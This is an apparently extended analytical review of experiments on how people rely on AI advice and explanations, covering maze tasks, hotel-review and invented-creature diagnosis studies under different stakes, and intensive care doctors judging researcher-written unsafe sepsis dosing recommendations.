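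This is the closest the maze studies come to measuring perceived impediment, but the measure can't record a negative value. The offer never went above 100 credits, so people could give up pay to get an explanation but not to avoid one. Someone who hated the written directions and refused them every time would have ended with a value just above zero. An average of 7 credits could therefore include quite a few people who found the directions a nuisance.

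### A worked example

The account is easier to apply with numbers. The formula and figures here are an illustration and don't come from Vasconcelos and colleagues:

$$\text{gain from checking} = p \times d \times L - c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the error, *L* is the loss from acting on the error, and *c* is the cost of checking, including effort and delay. Suppose a loan officer is deciding whether to read the explanation for an AI's recommendation. The AI is wrong in one case in ten, and reading the explanation reveals half of its errors but takes $5 worth of the officer's time.

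| Situation | Expected loss avoided | Cost of checking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss ($40) | 0.1 × 0.5 × $40 = $2 | $5 | −$3 |
| Large loss ($1,000) | 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $50 | $5 | $45 |
| Large loss, with a deadline | 0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $50 | $60 | −$10 |
| Large loss, explanation reveals no errors | 0.1 × 0 × $1,000 = $0 | $5 | −$5 |

Checking is worthwhile whenever the loss *L* is greater than *c*/(*pd*), which is $100 without the deadline and $1,200 with it. Without the deadline, the officer does better to skip the explanation when $40 is at stake and to read it when $1,000 is at stake. With the deadline, reading it isn't worthwhile even at $1,000, perhaps because another customer will leave if the officer takes too long.

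No potential loss is large enough to justify reading an explanation that reveals no errors. The officer loses $5 by reading it whether the loan is for $40 or $1 million. Higher stakes favour checking only if the explanation helps people find errors. The formula includes any hindrance from the explanation in the cost *c*, so a useful explanation can be worth reading when a lot is at stake but not when little is.

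High stakes can even lead people to skip a moderately useful explanation. Suppose the officer could also read the full application, which costs $20 and reveals 90 per cent of the AI's errors. With $200 at stake, reading the explanation gains $5 and reading the application loses $2. With $1,000 at stake, reading the explanation gains $45 and reading the application gains $70. An officer who reads only one of the two should choose the explanation when $200 is at stake and the application when $1,000 is at stake. So someone who skips explanations on important decisions may be checking the AI more carefully by another method.

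The AI's accuracy matters too. If it were wrong only once in a hundred cases, reading the explanation with $1,000 at stake would gain nothing, because the expected loss avoided would be just $5. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which develops a formal model of checking time, predicts that when an AI improves but still makes enough errors to be worth checking, workers who know its error rate will check less and miss as many errors as before. Making the AI's work easier to verify, by contrast, should reduce both the missed errors and the total time.

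The loan officer knows *p* and *d*, but real users have to guess them. Someone who wrongly believes that explanations reveal errors will read more of them as the stakes rise, without benefit. The formula also assumes that a useless explanation wastes only the time it takes to read. An explanation that makes a wrong recommendation look right does further damage, which grows with the stakes. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong recommendations, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

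### Why mazes are unusual

Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their mazes were a controlled, low-stakes task and that their explanations were "perfect". When the line showing the AI's route crosses a wall, anyone can see that the route is wrong. Most AI explanations show only which features influenced the answer. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task by hand.

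*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film is terrible. An AI highlights the praise and calls the review positive. The highlights look reasonable, and the reader can't tell that the AI is wrong without reading the rest of the review. Even in a maze, the AI's answer can be harder to check if people have to find which of three exits has the shortest route. The AI's route to one exit doesn't help much, because they still have to work out the routes to the other two.

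Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. For medical and business decisions, researchers have since built explanations that are meant to be easy to check.

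The maze results may depend heavily on the task. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both early because the predicted effects weren't appearing. They attribute this to the hard version being too easy, since many people skimmed its five paragraphs for key words. That is plausible, but the account's main support still comes from a task chosen after another had failed.

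Zhang, Buchner and colleagues report the opposite pattern to the mazes in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on the AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The two results are compatible if explanations reduce overreliance when they help people recognise an error. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, however big the maze, but a list of influential features may help only someone who already has a good idea of the answer.

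Making an explanation easier to use doesn't always help either. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 474 participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI. A partial explanation leaves some of the work to the user, who may notice mistakes while doing it.

The bonus is also a limited stand-in for high stakes. A participant who chose the wrong exit only missed out on 50 cents, and people weigh losses and missed gains differently. Later experimenters have given errors more serious consequences. Some participants also said they enjoyed the mazes, which suggests they were doing them partly for fun. People who enjoy a puzzle may not mind the effort of checking. Clinicians with patients waiting are likely to mind it more. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had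 no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

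## Two experiments that raised the price of an error

In the maze studies, a wrong answer only meant missing out on a bonus. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, took money away for mistakes. Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, combined a larger bonus with a story in which a wrong diagnosis caused serious suffering. In both experiments, people took longer over their decisions when the stakes were higher, but they did not reliably make better ones. The results for reliance on the AI are hard to reconcile.

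### Hotel reviews with little at stake

Haduong and Smith borrowed the hotel review task from Schemmer and colleagues, in which people judge whether each review is real or fake before and after seeing the AI's answer. They wanted a task with almost no stakes of its own, so that any pressure would come from the payment rules. The task is also very hard. Paid writers produced the fake reviews, and people working alone are right only about 55 per cent of the time.

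The study has two versions, with different designs and conclusions. In the 2024 version, Haduong and Smith compared 85 people who saw only the AI's verdict with 76 who also saw an explanation. They reported that people relied on the AI more appropriately when the stakes were higher, whether or not they saw an explanation.

Higher stakes had very small effects. Across all 161 people, they raised resistance to wrong advice (RSR) by 0.03, and the payment rule accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation between people. Willingness to accept right advice (RAIR) fell by 0.02, which could be due to chance. Accuracy stayed at about 49 per cent. The baseline values of RAIR and RSR were unusually low, at 0.08 and 0.07, so they are probably shares of all decisions and not comparable with the figures from Schemmer and colleagues.

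"More appropriate" seems a generous description of this pattern, because the 2024 figures are at least as consistent with general wariness as with a better ability to tell good advice from bad. People who become slightly warier of everything the AI recommends will reject more bad advice and more good advice, and will end up no more accurate than before.

### The threat of losing 80 cents

For the revised version (2025), Haduong and Smith recruited 302 people and had each of them judge 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment rules:

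- **Bonus:** 50 cents for each correct answer.
- **Bonus and loss:** 50 cents for each correct answer, and 80 cents off for each wrong one.
- **Bonus with a deadline:** 50 cents for each correct answer given within 30 seconds.

About a third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also saw the review with influential words highlighted, and the rest saw a short justification written by ChatGPT. The AI had been right about 86 per cent of reviews in testing, but Haduong and Smith chose the 24 reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. After two practice reviews, nobody learned whether their answers were right.

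The threat of loss made people slower. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision than with the bonus alone, and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice before their final decision. Most of the extra effort therefore went into the review itself, before the AI's verdict appeared. Even after seeing the advice, they may have spent some of the extra 10 per cent rereading the review.

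The extra time brought no consistent gain. Compared with the bonus alone, the threat of loss had these effects:

| What people saw | Accepting right advice (RAIR) | Resisting wrong advice (RSR) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Little change | Down 6% | Slightly up |
| Verdict and highlighted words | Up | No change | Little change |
| Verdict and generated text | Down 5% | Down 8% | Slightly down |

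With the bonus alone, people who saw highlighted words accepted less of the system's correct advice than people who saw only its verdict. The threat of loss increased their acceptance only enough to make up that difference. Some of the highlights may have seemed senseless, since the system treated even the word "is" as a sign that a review was genuine.

All of these differences could be noise. Under each payment rule, a participant saw four reviews with right advice and four with wrong advice, so someone who is right about half the time alone supplies only about two cases for RAIR and two for RSR. With around 100 people in a group, each figure rests on roughly 200 cases, too few to distinguish a real difference of 5 to 8 points from chance. The published regression models don't show whether the loss itself had an effect, because they combine the loss and the deadline in a single "pressure"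 variable. Pressure was associated with lower accuracy (p = 0.007), but the deadline may account for most of that, because people with 30 seconds rushed, used only about 20 and did worse.

In the first row of the table, people who saw only the verdict gave up more of their right answers under threat of loss, yet finished slightly more accurate. Chance could explain this, and so could the extra 40 per cent of time spent on the first decision. If people started with more right answers, their final accuracy could rise even though they handled the AI's advice no better. RAIR and RSR wouldn't show that improvement, because both measure only whether people then kept or changed their first answer.

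### Reasons for either answer

When people could only gain a bonus, generated text was the most helpful kind of explanation and raised both RAIR and RSR. That advantage disappeared when people faced a possible loss.

Haduong and Smith suspect that the threat made people more sceptical of text that sounded generic. That would explain why people accepted less of the right advice, but it should also have made them resist more of the wrong advice, and they resisted less. If the drop is real, people became worse at telling good advice from bad, which is a different problem from trusting the AI too little.

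A better reason to doubt that closer reading would help is how Haduong and Smith produced the text. They gave ChatGPT a review labelled genuine or fake and asked it to explain the label in under 50 words. It could justify either label for the same review. It argued, for example, that one review must be fake because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no drawbacks. All 24 reviews were positive, so a version of that argument would fit most of them. Such text is hardly worth reading however high the stakes, like the explanation that revealed none of the AI's errors to the loan officer.

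It is surprising, then, that generated text helped at all. ChatGPT may have written weaker arguments for wrong labels, and attentive readers may have noticed. The early advantage could also have been luck, which would explain why it disappeared.

People's own methods had similar weaknesses. When asked how they judged the reviews, 24 participants mentioned grammar, typing errors and punctuation, and 23 mentioned how specific a review was. Eight looked for signs of human emotion, which can't have helped much because humans wrote the fake reviews too. Ten said they began to rely on the AI after its first few verdicts matched their own, but two judges who are each right about half the time will often agree by chance.

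### How much the loss mattered to people

For someone who is right 55 per cent of the time, the simple bonus is worth 27.5 cents per review on average. With the loss added, the same person loses 8.5 cents per review:

$$0.55 \times 50 - 0.45 \times 80 = -8.5$$

Participants had to get about 62 per cent of the reviews right to break even. The threat of losing money therefore gave them a good reason to improve, but few knew how. They also had to judge every review, so they couldn't avoid losses by skipping the ones that baffled them.

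The sums were small, and Haduong and Smith limited participants' losses further by guaranteeing everyone at least $20 an hour. A participant who understood this had less reason to fear making repeated mistakes.

Haduong and Smith measured participants' attitudes to risk, expecting risk-averse people to be more careful. They used two questionnaires, and the results conflicted. A personality inventory classed 65 per cent of participants as risk-loving, while a series of choices between gambles classed 70 per cent of the same people as risk-averse. Neither score predicted accuracy or reliance. The only direct sign that anyone was thinking about the threat of losing money came from two participants, who wrote that they were determined not to lose any of their bonus.

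### Diagnosing invented creatures

Johnson wanted a task that resembled medical diagnosis but that anyone could learn in a few minutes. The patients are imaginary animals made of blocks, and the disease is "osteocuboid degeneration". An animal is sick if its X-ray shows at least two of four symptoms: a sharply bent spine, misshapen main bones, a marked difference between its two sets of bones, or stretched arms. Most healthy animals also have some bend in the spine, and their bones vary in shape, so the hard part is judging when a feature is extreme enough to count as a symptom.

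The AI was a real image classifier that Johnson had trained on 40,000 of these X-rays. It was right about 90 per cent of the time on images similar to those, but its accuracy fell to about 70 per cent in the experiment because Johnson posed the creatures in more extreme positions. The setup imitates a common problem in hospitals, where a system is used on patients who differ from those in its training data.

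Participants studied a tutorial and practised with feedback. They then diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, and afterwards diagnosed the same 40 in a different order with the AI's diagnosis, but no explanation, beside each one. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 40. In pilot tests, people hadn't noticed that the X-rays were the same.

The 52 people in the analysis worked under one of two sets of conditions:

| | Low stakes (24 people) | High stakes (28 people) |
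|---|---|---|
| The disease | Mild, with simple, low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive and costly treatment that causes severe distress if the diagnosis is wrong |
| Largest bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | Above 90% |
| Accuracy needed for part of it | Above 60% | 75% |
| Reminders during the task | No | Yes |

Everyone received £4.50 in the end, but they learned this only afterwards.

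### Slower, and more often misled

Johnson predicted that people with more at stake would take longer, make more accurate diagnoses and reject more of the AI's errors. Only the first prediction was correct. The two groups took about the same time when working alone. Once the AI's diagnoses appeared, both groups sped up, but the high-stakes group was slower (d = 0.44). A person picked at random from the high-stakes group would be slower than a person picked at random from the other group about 62 per cent of the time.

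Accuracy rose in both groups when participants saw the AI's diagnoses, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. But the high-stakes group accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses (r = 0.27). If one participant were picked at random from each group, the high-stakes participant would accept more wrong diagnoses about 66 per cent of the time.

The high-stakes group more often followed the AI when it was wrong, even though the bonus rules gave that group more reason not to copy it. A participant who copied the AI on every X-ray would have scored 70 per cent, which would have earned part of the bonus in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. Participants could also see that the AI made six mistakes in the 20 practice X-rays, because the true diagnoses were displayed.

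Participants may have doubted that they could do better alone. A target of 90 per cent is discouraging when the task is hard, and a nervous participant may have seen the AI as the safer choice. They may also have wanted to share the blame for a diagnosis with serious consequences. Johnson's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The result is also only borderline significant, since an r of 0.27 with 52 people corresponds to a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. The difference in time is reported as significant, but a d of 0.44 between groups of this size would normally give a p-value of about 0.12 on a two-sided test.

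Johnson's measure also includes more cases than RSR. It covers all 12 of the AI's wrong diagnoses, including any where the participant had already made the same mistake alone. Participants may therefore have accepted some errors that they would have made without the AI.

Differences between the groups may also have contributed. Before the task, the high-stakes group was a little more inclined to trust AI (3.96 against 3.74 out of 5) and reported less knowledge of machine learning (3.48 against 3.89). Johnson recruited 60 people and excluded eight, seven for finishing in under 20 minutes and one because of corrupted data. If the groups began with 30 people each, the low-stakes group lost six and the high-stakes group two. Removing a larger number of careless people from the low-stakes group would make its remaining members look better at spotting the AI's errors. It would also make them look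 slower, so it can't explain why the high-stakes group took longer.

The story and the bonus also may not have made people feel that more was at stake. Both groups gave the importance of an accurate diagnosis a median rating of 5, and the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.69). Johnson argues that the extra time shows the high-stakes group cared more. That is possible, because 5 appears to be the top of the scale, so people who chose it could not have given a higher rating. But this argument uses the time difference as evidence both that the stakes felt higher and that higher stakes slow people down, and it can't independently support both claims.

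### Why the results don't combine

Under Haduong and Smith's loss rule, every mistake cost the same amount. Each person worked under all three payment rules within half an hour, so some of the caution produced by the threat of a loss could have carried over into the next set of reviews. Johnson gave each person only one set of conditions, but changed the story, the size of the bonus and the accuracy target together, so any of these changes could explain any difference in how the high-stakes participants behaved. The bonus also required 75 per cent accuracy. Below that score, one more mistake cost nothing, so anyone who thought the target was out of reach had no financial reason to try harder.

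The closest comparison on wrong advice is between Johnson's participants and the people in the revised review study who saw only the AI's verdict. Both groups saw recommendations without reasons, and both seemed to resist wrong advice less when more was at stake. The result went in the opposite direction in the 2024 version of the review study and in the mazes, where people accepted fewer wrong answers for 50 cents than for 1 cent. None of the three results from the reviews and the creatures is strong enough to settle the disagreement.

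Neither experiment provides much evidence on whether people with a lot at stake find explanations a hindrance. Johnson showed participants no explanations, while Haduong and Smith showed explanations but measured time and answers rather than asking whether the explanations got in the way. Both experiments recruited crowdworkers for tasks of 30 to 45 minutes, and neither asked them whether they were in a telic state, as Desselles and Apter recommend. Someone who volunteers to diagnose block-shaped animals might enjoy the task even with £4.50 at stake.

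### Wrong answers about films

Larger experiments have since found a clearer benefit from small stakes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In three of their studies, each with more than 800 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. The other participants' answers did not affect their pay.

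The arrows show the change from no stakes to stakes:

| Study | Requests for AI advice, out of six | Correct answers with AI available | Correct answers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 28% → 33% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 28% → 27% |
| Advice shown automatically, with reminders | Not applicable | 7% → 14% | 27% → 27% |

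When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In the two studies with reminders, money made no difference to people who had no AI, so the improvement probably came from ignoring the AI rather than trying harder to remember the film. Accuracy improved even when the advice appeared automatically, so people must have rejected some advice they had already seen.

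But the AI was almost always wrong, so any reduction in its influence counted as an improvement. These experiments can't show whether people became better at recognizing bad advice or just followed the AI's advice less often. If the AI had usually been right, the same wariness could have cost them money. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere.

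Most of the harm from the AI remained when the stakes were raised. With money at stake in the first of these studies, people with access to the AI declined to answer only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people without it. On the published averages, those with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and those without it about 8 cents. Even so, people with the AI were more confident, averaging 73.5 out of 100 compared with 37.7 for those without it.

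Shaw and Nave report a similar result for reasoning problems in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback improved their performance, but a faulty AI still lowered their accuracy. An accurate AI added to the benefit of the incentives. Payment and feedback were introduced together, so the improvement can't be attributed to payment alone.

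### More effort and better reliance

Extra effort improves reliance only if it helps people find the AI's errors, as it does in a maze. With the hotel reviews, a participant could reread a fake review several times, find no typing errors and feel more certain that it was genuine. The creature task falls somewhere in between, because the symptoms are real and visible, but the AI made its mistakes on creatures in unusual positions, which may also have been the hardest ones for people.

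This would explain why higher stakes helped in the mazes and did little for accuracy in the other two tasks. But it is an explanation after the fact, and it doesn't explain why Johnson's high-stakes group accepted more wrong diagnoses. The extra effort would have had to do some harm there, perhaps by giving people time to talk themselves out of a correct first impression.

These results also don't mean that thinking is useless when the stakes are high, because Johnson didn't control how long anyone took, and people take longer for different reasons. When little is at stake, the people who linger over an X-ray may mostly be those who have noticed something worth checking. If a wrong diagnosis sounds terrible, people who don't know what to look for may linger too, which would raise the average time, but much of the added time would be hesitation.

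So taking longer over a decision is weak evidence of better reliance on the AI. It isn't good evidence that someone is studying the AI's advice either, because in the review experiment most of the added time came before participants saw any advice. Crowdworkers with a few pounds or dollars at stake may also be a poor guide to professionals. Doctors have years of training in what to check, so extra time to think about a dose may help them more than it helped people who had just learned about osteocuboid degeneration.

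## Intensive care doctors and a sepsis dosing adviser

The doctors in the sepsis simulation at Imperial College London had relevant training, unlike the crowdworkers who diagnosed invented creatures. Nagendran and colleagues reported where the doctors looked, and Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) reported what they decided in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The two papers count as one study because they describe the same sessions.

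### Six patients and two drugs

Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six patients in turn, as if on a ward round. All six had sepsis, each from a different cause: pneumonia, a urinary infection, COVID-19, a perforated gut, an infected heart valve and necrotising fasciitis (an infection that destroys tissue under the skin).

The doctor had a handover note as well as the mannequin, chart and monitor. A member of the research team played the nurse and gave standard answers to any questions. After choosing doses of fluid and noradrenaline, the doctor rated their confidence and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. Senior doctors could ask for a second opinion.

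After seeing the AI's recommendation, the doctor rated how far they agreed with it, chose both doses again and could again ask for help. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This is a stricter test than disagreement, because a doctor can prefer a different dose without thinking the AI's dose is dangerous.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. They told the doctors that the system had done well on past patients' records but had not yet been tested on new patients. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with an infected heart valve whose blood pressure was already raised. For each patient, some doctors saw a safe recommendation and others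 saw an unsafe one. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93 per cent of the time.

### Four explanations on one screen

The four explanations imitated those for a system trained by reinforcement learning, which here means learning from past patients' records which doses tend to lead to better outcomes.

- A sentence in ordinary language described how much better the system expected its recommended doses to be than the alternatives. This comes from the difference between their Q-values, which are the system's estimates of how well things will eventually turn out after each choice.
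- A prediction showed how changing the doses would affect the patient's risk of dying in the short term.
- A ranking listed the five pieces of patient data that had contributed most to the recommendation.
- A set of three past cases showed the examples that had most influenced the system during training.

Every doctor saw all four explanations with every recommendation, so the study can't show what the doctors would have done with the recommendation alone. Nagendran and colleagues also kept each patient's explanations the same whether the recommended doses were safe or unsafe, because varying the explanations' quality would have required a larger experiment. A doctor might still have noticed that the reasons didn't fit an extreme dose, but nobody had designed the explanations to reveal the error. They may have been nearly as useless as the one in the loan officer example.

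### Stopping a dangerous dose

Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Of the 228 trials, 76 involved unsafe recommendations, and the doctors let through about 13 of these. They asked for senior help in about seven of those 13 cases. If these requests are counted as successes, the doctors caught 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations.

The abstract of Festor and colleagues' paper compares the 92 per cent with 29 per cent for safe advice. But the 29 per cent excludes requests for help, so the fair comparison is between 83 and 29 per cent. Counting every request as a success is also generous, because doctors asked for help in 40 per cent of trials before they had seen any advice, and in 57 per cent after seeing unsafe advice. The rise suggests that unsafe advice prompted some doctors to seek help, but many of the others who asked would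 probably have done so anyway.

The 29 per cent looks like underreliance, but it is harder to judge because there is no agreed right dose in sepsis and the doctors differed widely before the AI gave any advice. Among those with usable eye-tracking data, a doctor's first fluid dose was on average 217 ml an hour away from the group's average for that patient. A doctor who had planned to give very little fluid could have had sound reasons to stop a recommendation that most colleagues would consider safe.

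Doctors changed at least one dose in 46 per cent of trials. The averages below combine the changes made by all 38 doctors with the final doses of the 19 who had usable eye-tracking data. Noradrenaline doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Final distance from the AI's fluid dose | 171 ml/h | 155 ml/h |
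| Change in noradrenaline | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Final distance from the AI's noradrenaline dose | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was so far from normal practice. This explanation fits the fluid doses but not the noradrenaline doses, which changed eight times as much after unsafe advice. If the changes were towards the advice and the 19 doctors were typical, doctors moved about a fifth of the way to the AI's noradrenaline dose after both safe advice, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), and unsafe advice, 0.08/(0.08 + 0.30). This calculation is rough, but Festor and colleagues also found no significant difference in the weight doctors gave to safe and unsafe advice.

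A doctor can reject a dangerous dose recommendation and still choose a dose closer to it. Asking a colleague for help may limit the damage. For at least one patient, unsafe advice clearly shifted the noradrenaline doses of the group as a whole, but did not clearly shift those of the doctors who felt able to decide without a colleague.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. Only two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted dangerous doses they had intended to stop.

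### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore glasses with one camera facing forwards and two pointed at their eyes. Printed codes around the room helped the researchers tell whether a doctor was looking at the chart, the monitor, the mannequin, the AI screen or a particular explanation. They counted fixations, the brief moments when the eyes hold still on one spot.

The glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 doctors. Six of those 19 were senior, compared with 55 per cent of all 38, so the gaze results are mostly about junior doctors. About 15 of the 19 doctors without usable data must have been senior. Festor and colleagues see no evidence that the missing data biased the sample, but their figures suggest it did.

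These doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a difference of 37 per cent (p = 0.002). They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the extra attention to the recommendation itself.

The study leaves open whether unsafe advice changed how much doctors looked at the explanations. Fixations rose from 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, a 25 per cent increase that would matter if it were real. But the published confidence intervals imply that the true difference could be anything from about 4 fewer fixations to about 42 more. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. They also compared the safe and unsafe trials as if they came from separate groups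 of doctors. Comparing each doctor's unsafe trials with the same doctor's safe ones might have given a clearer answer.

The doctors also didn't look at the chart, monitor or mannequin significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They seem to have spent the extra time looking at the strange dose rather than investigating why the AI had recommended it.

The doctors did look at the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues divided the share of gaze each object received by the share of the doctor's view it took up, so random looking would produce a ratio of 1. The ratio was 6.1 for the past cases, 5.3 for the predicted risk of death, 4.2 for the comparison with other doses and 3.3 for the ranked patient data.

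A ratio above random looking is easy to reach, because random looking would include plenty of time on the floor and walls. The AI screen was also a 60-inch television beside the bed, which would be hard to miss. A high ratio also doesn't mean that something mattered more to the decision. The paper chart held the patient's observations and blood results, yet its ratio was only 1.6.

The doctors' blink rates give a different impression from the ratios. The doctors blinked about 6 times a minute while looking at the chart and 20 times a minute while looking at the AI screen. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have looked at the AI's output often without studying it closely. Part of the difference could also be because a paper chart takes more effort to read than a very large screen.

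### High ratings and long looks

After the session, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations in general at an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated the past cases much lower, at 1.4.

Doctors rated the past cases the least useful of the explanations, yet looked at them the most relative to chance. This is probably because the past cases contained a lot of text, while the ranked patient data was mainly a graphic that doctors could take in quickly. If so, the longer looks reflect reading time rather than usefulness. This is the study's closest evidence that an explanation hindered doctors, since the past cases apparently took the most effort and helped the least. But the researchers asked how useful the explanations were, not whether they got in the way.

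Gaze is therefore an ambiguous measure of engagement with explanations. It may be a better measure of engagement with the recommendation itself. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and Huang in which people doing a spatial reasoning task agreed more with the AI's recommendation if they spent more of their time looking at it, although they didn't report trusting it more.

### Hindrance, redundancy or too few doctors

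There are at least three ways to read the small difference in attention to the explanations. The doctors may have found them a hindrance. They may not have needed them, because their clinical knowledge was enough to expose a bad dose. Or they may have used them more when the advice was unsafe, in a study too small to detect it. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Reading | With time to spare | On a busy ward |
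|---|---|---|
| Hindrance | Doctors avoid the explanations, rate them poorly and work faster without them | Doctors avoid them more and complain more |
| Unnecessary | Doctors catch extreme doses just as often without explanations, and want reasons mainly when an error is less obvious | Doctors still catch most extreme doses without explanations |
| Study too small | A larger study finds more looks at the explanations when advice is unsafe | No particular prediction |

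The high overall rating and the above-chance gaze both suggest that the explanations didn't hinder the doctors, though the past cases may have. But the simulation was unlikely to reveal hindrance because the doctors were under no time pressure. The researchers had allowed 45 minutes for six patients, and the doctors with gaze data took an average of 5.4 minutes for each. On a real ward, a minute spent reading an explanation might delay another patient's treatment, and clinicians in interviews have complained about displays that take too long to read.

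After a dangerous recommendation, the doctors gave most of their extra attention to the dose rather than the explanations. They were not under time pressure, which makes it more likely that they didn't need the explanations or didn't expect to learn anything from them.

The earlier experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, with 86 intensive care doctors at computers, did compare the AI's recommendations with and without an explanation, and the explanation made little difference to what doctors prescribed. The AI's doses alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the doses with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml. Noradrenaline prescriptions shifted by 0.05 in both cases. Doctors took 79 seconds per patient without the explanation and 83 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

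This could mean that the doctors didn't need an explanation, or that they needed a better one. The explanation showed only which patient data had influenced the AI most, and several doctors commented that the items listed made no physiological sense. On average, doctors rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5.

It seems most likely that the doctors recognised the danger of the extreme doses in the simulation without help. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so an overdose would have stood out at once. A modest increase in attention to the explanations is compatible with this, since some doctors could have checked the reasons out of curiosity after deciding that the dose was wrong.

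### When clinicians can leave explanations alone

In the simulation, the explanations appeared on the screen whether or not the doctors wanted them. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) reports how often clinicians used explanations in a different prescribing task. Forty-two clinicians from 23 British hospitals read descriptions of 12 patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each patient could switch to oral antibiotics. They received an AI's advice for some of the patients.

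When explanations were available, the clinicians used them only 9 per cent of the time. They could still spot and ignore incorrect advice, and took about as long with the AI as without it. They gave the system a good usability score of 72.3 out of 100.

The low figure is stronger evidence of limited interest than the gaze data, since people can look at a large screen without wanting to read it. But the figure doesn't show whether the clinicians found the explanations unnecessary or a nuisance.

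### Harder cases and less obvious errors

Explanations may have been unnecessary in the simulation because the errors were so glaring. If so, doctors should want more from an AI when the right treatment is unclear, and *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. The researchers followed six intensive care teams on their rounds and asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while working through complex sepsis cases on a computer. AI information caused friction when it concerned routine steps, such as starting treatment for low blood pressure. Doctors were more open to it on matters of judgement, such as how much fluid to give.

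Some of the doctors came close to saying that the adviser got in their way. One asked why they had to look at options that no reasonable colleague would choose. Another wanted to make their own assessment of the patient before seeing the AI's advice.

The content of the display also made a difference. One version listed what the patient had in common with similar past patients, much like an explanation based on important features, and the researchers saw no sign that this list influenced anyone. That version also listed what was unusual about the patient. For one woman, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, but her latest scan showed none. Four of the five doctors who saw this spent extra time resolving the contradiction and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. With so few doctors and no measure of whether they were right, this is only weak evidence that people will work through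 extra information when it raises a question they need to answer.

A larger experiment tested whether doctors can handle weak advice in such cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. The decision was again about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, this time for the next four hours. Five experts had rated every possible treatment, so the researchers could count how often physicians chose one with the top rating. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, and treated one patient without any:

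| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice. But physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those told which options to avoid, and far better than they would have done if they had always followed the AI's advice.

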